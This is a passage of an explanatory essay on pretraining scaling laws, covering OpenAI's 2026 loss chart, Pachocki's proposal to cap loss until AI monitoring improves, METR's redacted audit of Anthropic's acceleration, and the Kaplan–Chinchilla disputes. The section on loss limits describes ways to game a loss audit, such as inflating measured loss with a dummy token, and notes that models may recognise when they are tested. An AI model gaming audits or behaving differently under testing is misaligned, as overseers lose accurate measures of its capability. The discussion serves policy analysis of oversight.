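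More compute could have produced the bend without any new ideas. In 2025, a commenter in the forum discussion of *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* expected training compute to keep growing on trend until 2026, when data-centre sites of about one gigawatt for a single AI company would be complete, including OpenAI's at Abilene in Texas. That date fits, and the size of the other large model of that spring fits too. According to leaked Anthropic drafts described by The Decoder, Mythos is larger than the company's Opus models and very expensive to serve. Two rivals trained much bigger models within months of each other, which suggests a common cause, and new hardware is an obvious candidate.

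But steady growth in compute, even fast growth, doesn't by itself make the curve accelerate. Compute explains the acceleration only if OpenAI had used less compute than it could have on its base models for a while and then caught up, which gw calls a compute overhang. In that case, the compute explanation is part of the backlog explanation.

Better methods and better data raise a similar difficulty. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) paired each year's published training recipe from 2019 to 2025 with each year's public dataset and tested the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At their largest budget, 10^19 FLOP, newer data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes cut it by 3.7. If the two factors multiply, the public state of the art became about 44 times as efficient in six years, or a little under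 twice as efficient each year. This is good evidence that such gains are large and data matters more than outsiders tend to assume. But the models were tiny. Meta used nearly four million times as much compute on its largest Llama 3 model. Steady gains would also make OpenAI's curve steeper throughout, without a bend in 2026. To produce a bend, OpenAI would need either an unusually large discovery or several smaller ones ready to introduce.

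AI assistance is the explanation with the most serious implications, because a better model could find better pretraining methods, which would produce a still better model. Pachocki thinks this cycle could begin in earnest soon. He has watched long-standing mathematical questions get answered one after another, and he suggests that pretraining research could see a similar rush of results as early as 2027. As of 2026, he says, the most recent OpenAI models already include "meaningful design contributions" from AI, but automation explains only a smaller part of the acceleration.

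The order of events fits his view. If AI made its main contributions to the latest models, it cannot have caused a change that began with GPT-5.3. It may well account for some of the later fall, but outsiders cannot check how much. OpenAI has reason to exaggerate AI's contribution, because it makes the products look impressive, and also to understate it, because self-improvement alarms regulators.

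### Could the bend be an artefact?

According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible, partly because OpenAI has acknowledged that its held-out set is small. Testing every model on the same text reduces this problem, because an unusually hard or easy sample moves all the points in the same direction. But progress on one small body of code may not match progress on text in general.

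The tokenizer is a more concrete worry, and the formula for bits per byte shows how much it could matter. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used the cl100k tokenizer, and OpenAI switched to o200k with GPT-4o in 2024. The new tokenizer has about twice the vocabulary, which tends to make tokens longer and so raise the loss per token. If OpenAI did not correct for the change, its chart understates the progress from GPT-4 to later models.

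If o200k tokens were 5% longer than cl100k tokens on OpenAI's code, a later model with a measured loss of 0.91 would compress as well as a cl100k model with a loss of 0.87. The plateau would then hide a fall of about 0.04, and METR's ratio would drop from seven to around four. To remove the bend altogether, the loss would have to have fallen by 0.156 a year before 2026, or about 0.43 over the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. That would require o200k tokens to be nearly 90% longer than cl100k tokens, far more than doubling the vocabulary would make them.

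The switch also happened in the wrong year to explain the fall. A second switch in 2026, to tokens about 16% shorter, could in principle have lowered the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 with no improvement in compression. There is no sign that OpenAI made such a change, and a company that uses this number to steer its research would have noticed the effect.

The training data could also make the chart misleading, and this is harder to rule out. A developer that puts more code into its training mix will get a lower loss on code, whether or not the model has improved at anything else. Raschka lists adjusting the proportion of code among the unglamorous work that may still yield gains in pretraining. Patel and Han chose not to compare their models by loss on a fixed dataset because they were varying the training data. OpenAI's chart compares models in that way. If the company shifted its mix towards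 code in 2026, when coding products had become central to its business, some of the bend reflects specialisation. If its own models wrote part of the code in the evaluation set, newer models from the same family may also predict that code unusually well.

The same chart for ordinary prose, or for several kinds of text at once, would resolve most of this uncertainty. Pachocki acknowledges that the choice of dataset affects the result, and suggests evaluating older and newer models together on general text. The mathematical results are some evidence that the improvement is not purely an artefact, because a model that had only become better at OpenAI's house style would not be expected to solve open problems. That evidence is indirect, since reinforcement learning also improved those models. A later section discusses how loss relates to ability.

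### Why nobody can fit a scaling law to these charts

OpenAI gives no compute, model size or amount of data for its 13 models, so outsiders can only plot each loss against a date. When compute, methods and data all change over time, a curve fitted to dates shows only their combined effect, and extending it requires assuming that the same mix of changes will continue.

The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 illustrates how little the loss reveals alone. With the Chinchilla constants and the best division between model size and data, the reducible part of the loss shrinks in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.154. Borrow that exponent for OpenAI's code, where it may well be wrong, and calculate how much more compute the fall would take with unchanged methods. The answer depends on the irreducible loss of the code, which Pachocki says OpenAI does not know:

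| Assumed irreducible loss | Reducible loss at 0.91 | Reducible loss at 0.76 | Compute needed, with unchanged methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 6 times |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 19 times |
| 0.6 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 74 times |

The published numbers are compatible with all three floors, so effective compute could have increased anywhere from sixfold to more than seventyfold. The chart also doesn't show whether OpenAI achieved the increase with more hardware or better methods. The distinction matters because a company that had used 19 times the compute would soon be constrained by the cost of another such increase, while one that had become 19 times as efficient could still spend more on compute.

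The same table shows that equal reductions in loss require ever larger increases in compute near the floor, so a steady fall in loss would not mean steady progress. Pachocki likewise expects smaller reductions in loss to bring larger leaps in intelligence as OpenAI approaches the floor.

Raschka asks for the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis. Even a relative scale would help, such as the one OpenAI used in 2023, which set GPT-4's compute to 1. Outsiders could then see whether the 2026 models lie on the same curve as their predecessors, which would suggest that the gains came from more compute, or below it, which would suggest better methods or data.

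OpenAI's own forecasts, which it has presumably kept making since GPT-4, would be even more useful. If the forecast for the mathematics model was close to 0.76, OpenAI's small runs already reflected whatever changed, and similar forecasts for later models deserve some trust. If it was 0.82, something happened at scale that the company didn't foresee. METR's analysis lists other data that would help interpret the acceleration. Kaplan says that loss can be used to forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but people outside Anthropic can't try this with his chart, because it plots loss over time.

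### Proposals to limit loss

Pachocki published the data to support a policy proposal. He wants developers to agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and commit not to cross each one until they reach a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He expects current auditing methods to become less reliable as loss falls, and models to get better at recognising when someone is testing them. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, he did not set a first limit or a date.

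A limit on loss has one clear advantage over a limit on training compute, because it caps how well a pretrained model can predict, however it is trained. A developer that doubles its efficiency can train a stronger model without exceeding a compute limit. A METR employee who writes as Tenobrus, speaking in a personal capacity and quoted by Mowshowitz, prefers loss to compute for this reason but doubts that it is exactly the right measure.

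Kaplan supports shared measures for pacing but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss, which he says a complete regime would have to mitigate. He stresses that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. A developer could therefore stop at the agreed loss and keep making the model more capable through later training. Pachocki acknowledges this in his own list of weaknesses, noting that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its loss.

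Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that existing base models are already good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build more capable systems despite the limit. They see this as a reason to add other limits to the proposal, not to reject it.

Their objection about gaming is that companies normally want a low loss, but a company under this limit would want its measured loss to stay high. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that never outputs the letter Z. It gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, and the penalty for zero probability is infinite, so a single Z in the test text makes the model's average loss infinite. An auditor would catch that at once. A less crude version might give half of the model's probability at every step to a meaningless token. This would raise its loss by 0.69, enough to make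 the model with a loss of 0.76 look far worse than GPT-3.5, and the developer could undo the change in a line of code.

Auditors could look for such tricks by reading the training code and data, and by training a model a little further to see whether hidden ability appears. Some cases would still be hard to judge because what looks like a trick could be an honest research decision. Larsen and colleagues ask how an auditor should judge a company that changes its tokenizer in a strange way, trains its models to predict several tokens at once, or uses data that worsens the measured loss in a way that is hard to reverse.

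They also worry that researchers would keep finding better pretraining methods under the limit and that their employers would hold these in reserve. If a company broke the agreement, or if someone stole or leaked the methods, capabilities could quickly jump back towards the original trend. OpenAI may have provided an unintended example of this in 2026, if gw is right that two years of stalled pretraining work reached its models within a few months. Larsen and colleagues still favour Pachocki's proposal as it stands, provided that a reasonable third party adjudicates it, though he names none in his post. They would support it much more strongly if it also limited how much unused algorithmic progress companies could accumulate.

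## What do audits, filings and press reports reveal about the unpublished results?

In the fullest outside review, METR staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data in 2026 and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence, so readers can't check that conclusion. Securities law penalizes false statements in a share prospectus but doesn't require companies to publish their training losses. Press reports of stalled pretraining at OpenAI described its released models fairly well, but too few loss figures are public to determine whether any model missed its forecast.

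### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and a week later they published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. They wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had sped up and how much of any speed-up came from using AI to do the research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models for the work.

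The team saw many of the results that developers normally keep private. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's summary of the data, which covers:

- the history of Anthropic's algorithmic efficiency and model strength, in both pretraining and reinforcement learning
- training compute in each area of work
- benchmark scores for unreleased models
- Anthropic's forecasts of a future model's metrics
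- headcount, spending on AI agents, and internal surveys of how much AI helps each team

METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, but these excluded some especially sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic judged information too sensitive to share even with METR.

The forecasts are the rarest item on the list. If METR saw a forecast before Anthropic had the result, Anthropic cannot revise it without METR noticing. METR could later compare the forecast with the result and publish only the percentage error and the extrapolation ratio. Outsiders would then learn a good deal about the quality of Anthropic's scaling laws without learning its methods. None of METR's headline findings is such a comparison.

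METR's main conclusion is that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, which would mean that a year of work now achieves what used to take anywhere from about 16 months to three years. METR had reason to expect a smaller speedup, because research has diminishing returns and progress depends heavily on growing compute, so a company would normally have to expand its other inputs a great deal to speed up this much. Most of the staff on the project accepted the figure of two after seeing the internal evidence, although they still disagreed among themselves.

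METR's access helped most in assessing the role of compute. METR is confident that faster growth in Anthropic's training compute did not cause the acceleration, although compute may have kept growing and contributing to progress. No outsider has been able to publish a similar finding for OpenAI, whose falling loss could reflect either more hardware or better methods.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, again with substantial uncertainty. If Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled and the causes simply add up, then without AI it would still be about 20% faster than before. The 80% applies to October 2026, not the whole year, because METR thinks other causes played a large part in the first acceleration, in late 2025.

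Some of the evidence for AI's role is poor. In informal Slack polls, staff using Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because staff answered with little effort and because one person's gain does not speed up a whole company equally. In its May 2026 review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR had already criticised the company's use of a staff survey, citing its sample size and framing, and concluded that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion.

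METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, experiments or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, which might have been its most useful finding for forecasting. But its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it is not confident in its current view. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the underlying analysis, so outsiders cannot tell whether METR found strong evidence that progress could continue or merely failed to find a limit.

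### The chart of Anthropic's capabilities index

The main public evidence for the acceleration is a chart of Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a version METR calls AECI. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The chart includes models that outsiders cannot test. Three of them, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October 2026. A fourth, Unreleased 2022, dates from Anthropic's early days. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 had reported an acceleration of 1.7, and Infobae attributes METR's higher figure to the new unreleased models.

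Mowshowitz accepts that, from the released models alone, one could argue for a single jump at Mythos and no other change in the trend, but he thinks the internal models rule this out. Suppose an index that used to rise by 10 points a year rises by 19. This could be a one-off jump of 9 points on top of the old trend, or a new trend of 19 points a year. Both accounts fit that year's data equally well, but the forecast gain for the next year is 10 points under the first and 19 under the second.

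Anthropic made the chart more informative by including models trained after the jump, which are the right evidence for telling these accounts apart. But three models that finished training within about four months are a short record for inferring a lasting rate, and they may share methods or a base model. Outside groups can check the scores if Anthropic releases the models.

The trend before October 2025 is open to more serious criticism. If the earlier slope is too shallow, the acceleration looks too large, as with METR's ratio for OpenAI's loss. METR warns that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low. When METR included models from all developers, the estimated acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. If the recent slope stayed the same, the earlier one would have to be about 36% steeper to produce that drop.

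Bot Mutiny describes two explanations that METR offers for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case the old slope is wrong and the acceleration is smaller than it looks. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the rivals' scores a poor guide to Anthropic's progress. Testing both old and new models on new benchmarks that no developer could have prepared for would help to distinguish the two explanations.

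The estimate of 1.4 can fall outside the confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 because the interval reflects the scatter of the scores under one analysis, not the choice of which models to include. Across all the alternatives METR tried, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. This wider range is the better guide for a reader with no strong view about which models belong in the fit. Given that range, the figure of two looks plausible but is far from established by the chart alone.

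METR presumably puts more weight on two than the chart alone would justify because it also saw the private evidence. The chart is also limited, whichever trend line is used, because benchmarks mostly test tasks that software can grade, and progress on messier work may be slower. METR lists this among the reasons it may be overestimating the acceleration, but it also notes that growth in the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact. Because reinforcement learning also raises benchmark scores, nobody could recover a pretraining scaling law from the index, even with a compute figure for every model.

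### What the redactions cost the reader

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR kept the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

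Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the decision in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks that concern METR.

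This is a reasonable argument for withholding methods, but a weaker one for withholding rates and forecast errors. A rival can't learn how to build anything from those, or from final losses. Yet the redactions affected results as well as methods. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the redactions limited METR's ability to give more detailed estimates of the acceleration.

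According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. The public cannot work through those interpretations or compare the evidence with other sources, so METR concludes that people have to rely on METR's own judgement far more than would be ideal.

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 gives some idea of how much a public version can leave out. In the public version, Anthropic credited AI with speeding up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, which METR read. The central estimate in the private version was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the overall speed-up might plausibly exceed two. From figures in the private version,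 METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

The public statement, "less than two", was consistent with that number but also with 1.3, and readers could not tell which was closer. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed their early warning threshold, so the choice of rounding mattered.

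This kind of work doesn't always require heavy redaction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. But that report covered the risk of agents acting outside their developers' control, which may require fewer trade secrets to explain than the speed of research, which is much harder to discuss without describing the research itself.

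METR's judgement deserves some weight because it took no fee, had publicly criticised Anthropic's reasoning six months earlier, and disclosed the disagreements within its own team. But it needs Anthropic's consent for any future access, and no other group has seen the same data. If another evaluator received the unredacted report and made its own estimate, that would test METR's interpretation without releasing anything to rivals.

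### Anthropic's prospectus and the limits of securities law

Anthropic filed a share prospectus in October 2026, before a stock-market listing planned for November. Unlike an audit, a prospectus is valuable as evidence because of the penalties for getting it wrong. Under the US Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over a materially false statement or misleading omission in the registration documents, generally without having to prove that the company intended to deceive them. A claim about pretraining therefore carries more legal risk in a prospectus than in a blog post.

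Securities law requires companies to disclose information that an investor would consider important, such as finances, major costs and business risks. It does not specifically require them to disclose training losses, fitted scaling constants or the results of failed runs. A company can therefore describe its dependence on ever larger training runs without publishing data that an outsider could use to fit a scaling curve.

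Companies use the risk factors section of a filing to warn of things that could go wrong, partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits. A warning that larger models may bring diminishing returns is not evidence that the company has seen any, since a cautious lawyer would include it either way. It is weak evidence that the company's pretraining had not clearly stalled, because US appeal courts have held that describing a risk as merely hypothetical can mislead investors if it has already happened.

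A prospectus is especially unlikely to include forecasts of model performance, although these would be the most useful results for testing a scaling law. US law gives listed companies some protection when their forward-looking statements turn out wrong, but the statutory protection excludes initial public offerings. A company that published the predicted loss of its next model would take on legal risk for little benefit, because few investors would know how to use the number.

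Companies usually limit their public statements around an offering so that regulators do not treat those statements as an attempt to sell shares outside the prospectus. Kaplan still published Anthropic's loss curve before the quiet period ended, and McCandlish had discussed METR's findings in public before the listing. Securities law may have affected the timing or wording of both disclosures.

After a listing, the main constraint is Regulation FD, which generally requires a company to make public any important non-public information it gives to investors or market professionals. The rule exempts people who have agreed to keep the information confidential, so a listed Anthropic could still show its training losses and forecasts to METR. The evaluators would then hold inside information, which gives both sides another reason to redact. Sharing results only with friendly researchers would also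 become riskier, though the company could still easily publish a figure to everyone at once.

### Did OpenAI's pretraining stall?

Before the developers released any loss values, much of the public evidence about their large training runs came from journalists' unnamed sources. In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, codenamed Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and that some staff found it no more reliable at certain tasks. Bloomberg reported days later that Orion had fallen short of OpenAI's hopes and described similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

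Readers could take these reports to mean that GPT-4.5's loss differed from the prediction, that its benchmark scores were disappointing, or that it was not worth its cost. A scaling law forecasts only the loss, so a model can match the forecast and still disappoint people who hoped that loss would bring larger improvements in ability.

OpenAI has never published a predicted loss for GPT-4.5, so outsiders cannot directly check whether the model achieved it. Its actual loss is on the chart OpenAI released in 2026, and Mowshowitz reads it as about level with GPT-5.5's. That probably puts it between GPT-4's 0.91 and GPT-5.6 Sol's roughly 0.82. The chart therefore rules out the most pessimistic interpretation, that a much larger pretraining run brought no improvement in prediction.

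A rough calculation shows why it doesn't settle the matter. If GPT-4.5 used ten times as much compute as GPT-4 with unchanged methods, and we again use the Chinchilla exponent of 0.154, the reducible loss should shrink by about 30%. The expected loss is then 0.82 if the irreducible loss of OpenAI's code is 0.6, 0.79 if it is 0.5, and 0.73 if it is 0.3. The actual loss would be at best close to the forecast in the first case and clearly worse in the last. On balance this suggests that GPT-4.5 did worse than forecast, but every assumption in the calculation is borrowed or guessed, and GPT-4.5's tokenizer may also have raised its measured loss relative to GPT-4's.

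Whether GPT-4.5's benchmark results were disappointing depends on the comparison. In OpenAI's launch figures, it scored 36.7% on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics contest. That was far above the 9.3% scored by GPT-4o, the previous general-purpose model, but far below the 87.3% scored by o3-mini, a small, cheaper model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length. The loss figures cannot explain the gap between GPT-4.5 and o3-mini, because o3-mini's advantage came mostly from reinforcement learning, whose effect pretraining loss does not measure.

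The evidence that GPT-4.5 was poor value is much stronger. OpenAI charged developers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 30 and 15 times the price of GPT-4o. Less than two months after the launch, it announced that it would withdraw the model from its API. The loss chart also supports this interpretation. In early 2025 OpenAI had a base model with a distinctly lower loss than GPT-4's, but the base model of GPT-5.2, released at the end of that year, was back near GPT-4's level. If OpenAI had considered the larger model worth its running costs, it would probably have built its main products on it.

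In late 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis went further, writing that OpenAI had not completed a successful full-scale pretraining run for a broadly deployed new frontier model since GPT-4o in May 2024. People sometimes leave out the deployment condition when they repeat this claim, which makes it appear false because OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a very large pretrained model, nine months after GPT-4o. The full claim fits the loss data well, because OpenAI's widely used models showed almost no improvement in loss until 2026.

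It also fits other histories. OpenAI might have started large runs that failed, chosen not to start any, or successfully trained smaller base models that matched GPT-4's loss and cost much less to serve. The last would be an engineering success, but it would look like stagnation on a chart of loss against date. A run that OpenAI abandoned would probably not appear on the chart. Greg Brockman's description of Spud as the result of two years of research is compatible with any of these accounts.

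The distinctions mattered for policy at the time. Caputo relied on these press reports in a 2025 argument about regulating training compute, and needed to know whether extra pretraining compute was yielding less than before. The reports mostly showed that one expensive model was hard to justify as a product. A regulator who treated that as evidence of a plateau would have been badly prepared for 2026, when OpenAI's loss fell further in a few months than in the previous three years.

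## Can a law fitted on small open models predict the loss of a frontier model?

A law fitted to small open models is a reasonable guide to the shape of a frontier model's loss curve, but it can't predict the loss accurately enough to be much use as a forecast, because it doesn't supply the curve's constants. Small models can also help to rank methods, although some rankings change with scale. Much of what researchers know about these limits comes from a long disagreement over one exponent.

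### Why Kaplan and Chinchilla disagreed

Kaplan's team at OpenAI found that the best model size grows with training compute, C, as C^0.73, while the Chinchilla team at DeepMind found that it grows as C^0.50. Under the first rule, a developer with a thousand times more compute should train a model about 155 times larger on 6.5 times as many tokens. Under the second, the developer should increase both about 32-fold. DeepMind suspected that OpenAI's learning-rate schedule caused the difference, but two studies in 2024 traced most of it to other details of the small runs.

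Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, point to the way OpenAI counted parameters. A language model contains an embedding, a table that stores a list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary, and OpenAI left this table out of the count. The table grows in proportion to the model's width, while the rest of the model grows roughly as the cube of the width. Using the sizes of DeepMind's models, Pearce and Song estimated

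total parameters = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

where N is the count without the embedding. When N is 10 million, the embedding doubles the total. It adds less than 4% at 1.5 billion, the size of OpenAI's largest model in the study, and 0.3% at 70 billion. OpenAI's models started at 768 parameters, so the omission distorted much of the range.

To test the explanation, Pearce and Song assumed that the Chinchilla law was correct and used it to simulate training curves for 20 models across OpenAI's range of sizes. They then left out the embedding parameters, as OpenAI had, and fitted a power law. The exponent was 0.74 with DeepMind's constants and 0.78 with a corrected set. They also trained five real models, all under 5 million parameters, and got 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embedding. The same law can therefore produce both teams' results. OpenAI had fitted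 a straight line to a short stretch of a gentle curve, and developers then extended that line to models over a hundred times larger.

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) analysed over 900 training runs with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. They first imitated OpenAI's setup on two public datasets, then corrected one detail after another.

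| Setup | Exponent on RefinedWeb | Exponent on OpenWebText2 |
|---|---|---|
| Close to OpenAI's | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Also counting the last layer's compute | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Also shortening the warmup | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Also matching learning-rate decay to each run's length | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tuning batch size and learning rate for each model size, without decay | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The first row is above 0.73 because OpenAI's raw runs gave 0.88, which the team then adjusted for batch size.

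The last layer turns the model's internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Ignoring it understates compute by about 10% for the largest models in the experiment and about 90% for the smallest. OpenAI trained every model with about 1.57 billion tokens of warmup, the opening stretch of training when the learning rate rises from near zero. That was more than the best total amount of training for some of the small models. OpenAI's batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each adjustment, was so large that the best small models would have been adjusted only a few hundred times. DeepMind suspected the decay of the learning rate, but this moved the exponent by only 0.03.

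These problems shrink as models grow, so they most affect researchers with the least compute, but careful work can overcome them. Porian and colleagues used runs of at most 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP, and their final fit gave an optimal model size within 15% of Chinchilla's at Chinchilla's compute, about 23,000 times that of their largest run. This is good evidence that the exponent of one half holds across teams, datasets and architectures. It doesn't show that loss predictions do, and Chinchilla's size was itself chosen using a fit and hadn't been confirmed as optimal.

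The exponent is also fairly robust to errors in parameter counts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* deliberately altered DeepMind's parameter counts in four ways and found that the main results withstood sizable errors. Additive and systematic errors affected the results most. If every count is wrong by the same factor, a line on logarithmic axes moves sideways and keeps its slope. But leaving out embedding parameters removes a different share of each model's count, which changes the slope.

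### Two sets of constants from the same runs

Forecasting a loss is harder than estimating an exponent for model size, because an outsider needs all five constants in the Chinchilla formula. The published values of those constants turned out to be wrong.

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Tamay Besiroglu and three colleagues at the research group Epoch AI re-examined DeepMind's results. They recovered the runs from the vector file of one of DeepMind's charts, reading each model's size and compute from the position of its dot and its loss from the dot's colour. The colour scale limits the precision of each loss to about 0.01. They excluded five outliers and fitted DeepMind's formula to the remaining 240 runs.

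The published constants fit these runs poorly for two reasons. First, DeepMind rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a model trained on 100 billion tokens. Second, its fitting program stopped too early because the team averaged the errors across runs instead of summing them, which made the remaining improvement look negligible. DeepMind's researchers confirmed this. The early stop also explains why they reported a range of only 0.454 to 0.455 for the model-size exponent. That precision would have required about 600,000 training runs, and they had fewer than 500.

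The refit is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The table compares its predictions with those from DeepMind's constants at three scales, all at 20 tokens per parameter. The smallest is well inside the range of DeepMind's experiments. The middle one is Chinchilla's scale, and the largest is a hypothetical run of 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP, about 816 times Chinchilla's compute.

| Constants | 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 2 trillion parameters, 40 trillion tokens |
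|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's, as published | 2.580 | 1.937 | 1.781 |
| DeepMind's, before rounding | 2.531 | 1.921 | 1.775 |
| Epoch AI's refit | 2.530 | 1.974 | 1.865 |

The losses predicted by the published constants and the refit differ by 0.037 at Chinchilla's scale and 0.084 at the largest. The unrounded constants match the refit to within 0.001 for the small model, but differ from it by 0.053 for Chinchilla and 0.089 for the largest run. A researcher who checked the unrounded constants and the refit against a few billion-parameter models would therefore see no reason to prefer either.

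The gap between the two predictions grows because the terms for model size and data shrink towards zero, leaving the irreducible loss. At 2 trillion parameters, irreducible loss makes up 97% of the refit's prediction. The two estimates of it differ by about 0.12, and the gap approaches that figure as models grow. Small runs provide little information about irreducible loss because their own loss is far above it. Even the refit's estimate has a standard error of 0.03.

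A difference of 0.084 corresponds to a great deal of compute. Under the published constants, a model with about ten times Chinchilla's compute would reach a loss of 1.865. Under the refit, reaching that loss would take 816 times Chinchilla's compute.

The refit is more believable than DeepMind's fitted formula. It fits the recovered data better, and its optimum at Chinchilla's budget is about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with DeepMind's two other methods, while the original formula's was about 70. These are good reasons to trust the refit near the data, but much weaker reasons to trust it for a run with 160,000 times the compute of the largest budget in DeepMind's fixed-compute series.

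### How much depends on the person fitting the curve

Other researchers found DeepMind's mistake because they could recover its data. Most published scaling laws are harder to check. Of the 51 papers that Li and colleagues surveyed, 28 describe how the curves were fitted, 19 provide analysis code, and 17 provide the scores or saved models. Most don't report any meaningful validation of the law. The models are also mostly small, and only 13 papers report training any with more than 2 billion parameters.

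The survey team also refitted three datasets, changing one decision at a time. They used the runs recovered from DeepMind's chart, those of Porian and colleagues, and new runs of their own with 12 million to 1 billion parameters. When they fitted DeepMind's data starting from its published constants, they got almost the same constants back, even though a search from many starting points found a fit with a smaller error. A researcher who starts from the accepted constants may therefore appear to confirm them even when others fit better.

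Removing models above about 100 million parameters from the researchers' own data also greatly changed the recommended ratio of tokens to parameters. Fitting only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter gave a recommendation below 18 for large compute budgets, while fitting only runs with at least 22 gave one above 22. Using a single learning rate for every model, a common way to save money, produced very different laws.

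Their survey found no agreement on how far researchers can safely extrapolate a law. An outsider's choice of public law is therefore somewhat arbitrary, since two defensible analyses can give different forecasts for the same frontier run and neither has a reliable error bar. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas have made comparisons easier by releasing losses and benchmark results for 485 existing models, which they used to estimate more than 1,000 scaling laws.

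### How well the shape holds up

The best-supported part of the method is the assumption that loss falls along a curve that slowly flattens. Researchers find this pattern across many datasets and architectures, and some apparent exceptions came from badly trained small models.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, tested how small a model can be and still follow the scaling curve. They fitted laws to models of 4 million to 34 million parameters, checked their choices on models of up to 134 million, and kept a 268-million-parameter model for the final test. They mainly varied how many combinations of hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate) they tried at each scale. With 4 combinations, no law was visible. With 16, the results were still too noisy to fit, and with 64, the law appeared but extrapolated weakly. With 256, it predicted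 the larger models accurately.

Small models need careful tuning because few settings suit them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Equally casual tuning therefore raises a small model's loss more than a large one's, and a curve fitted through the two is too steep. The extra tuning runs take little compute at this size. If data grows in step with model size, one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as about 65,000 runs with 4 million.

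The final test model was about eight times the size of the largest model in the fit, so the extrapolation ratio was about 60. Laws fitted to different samples of runs agreed near the data but diverged when the team extended the curves much further. The main cause was again the estimated irreducible loss, which varied widely between samples. These were the same models trained on the same data, so better tuning doesn't remove the problem in the Chinchilla example.

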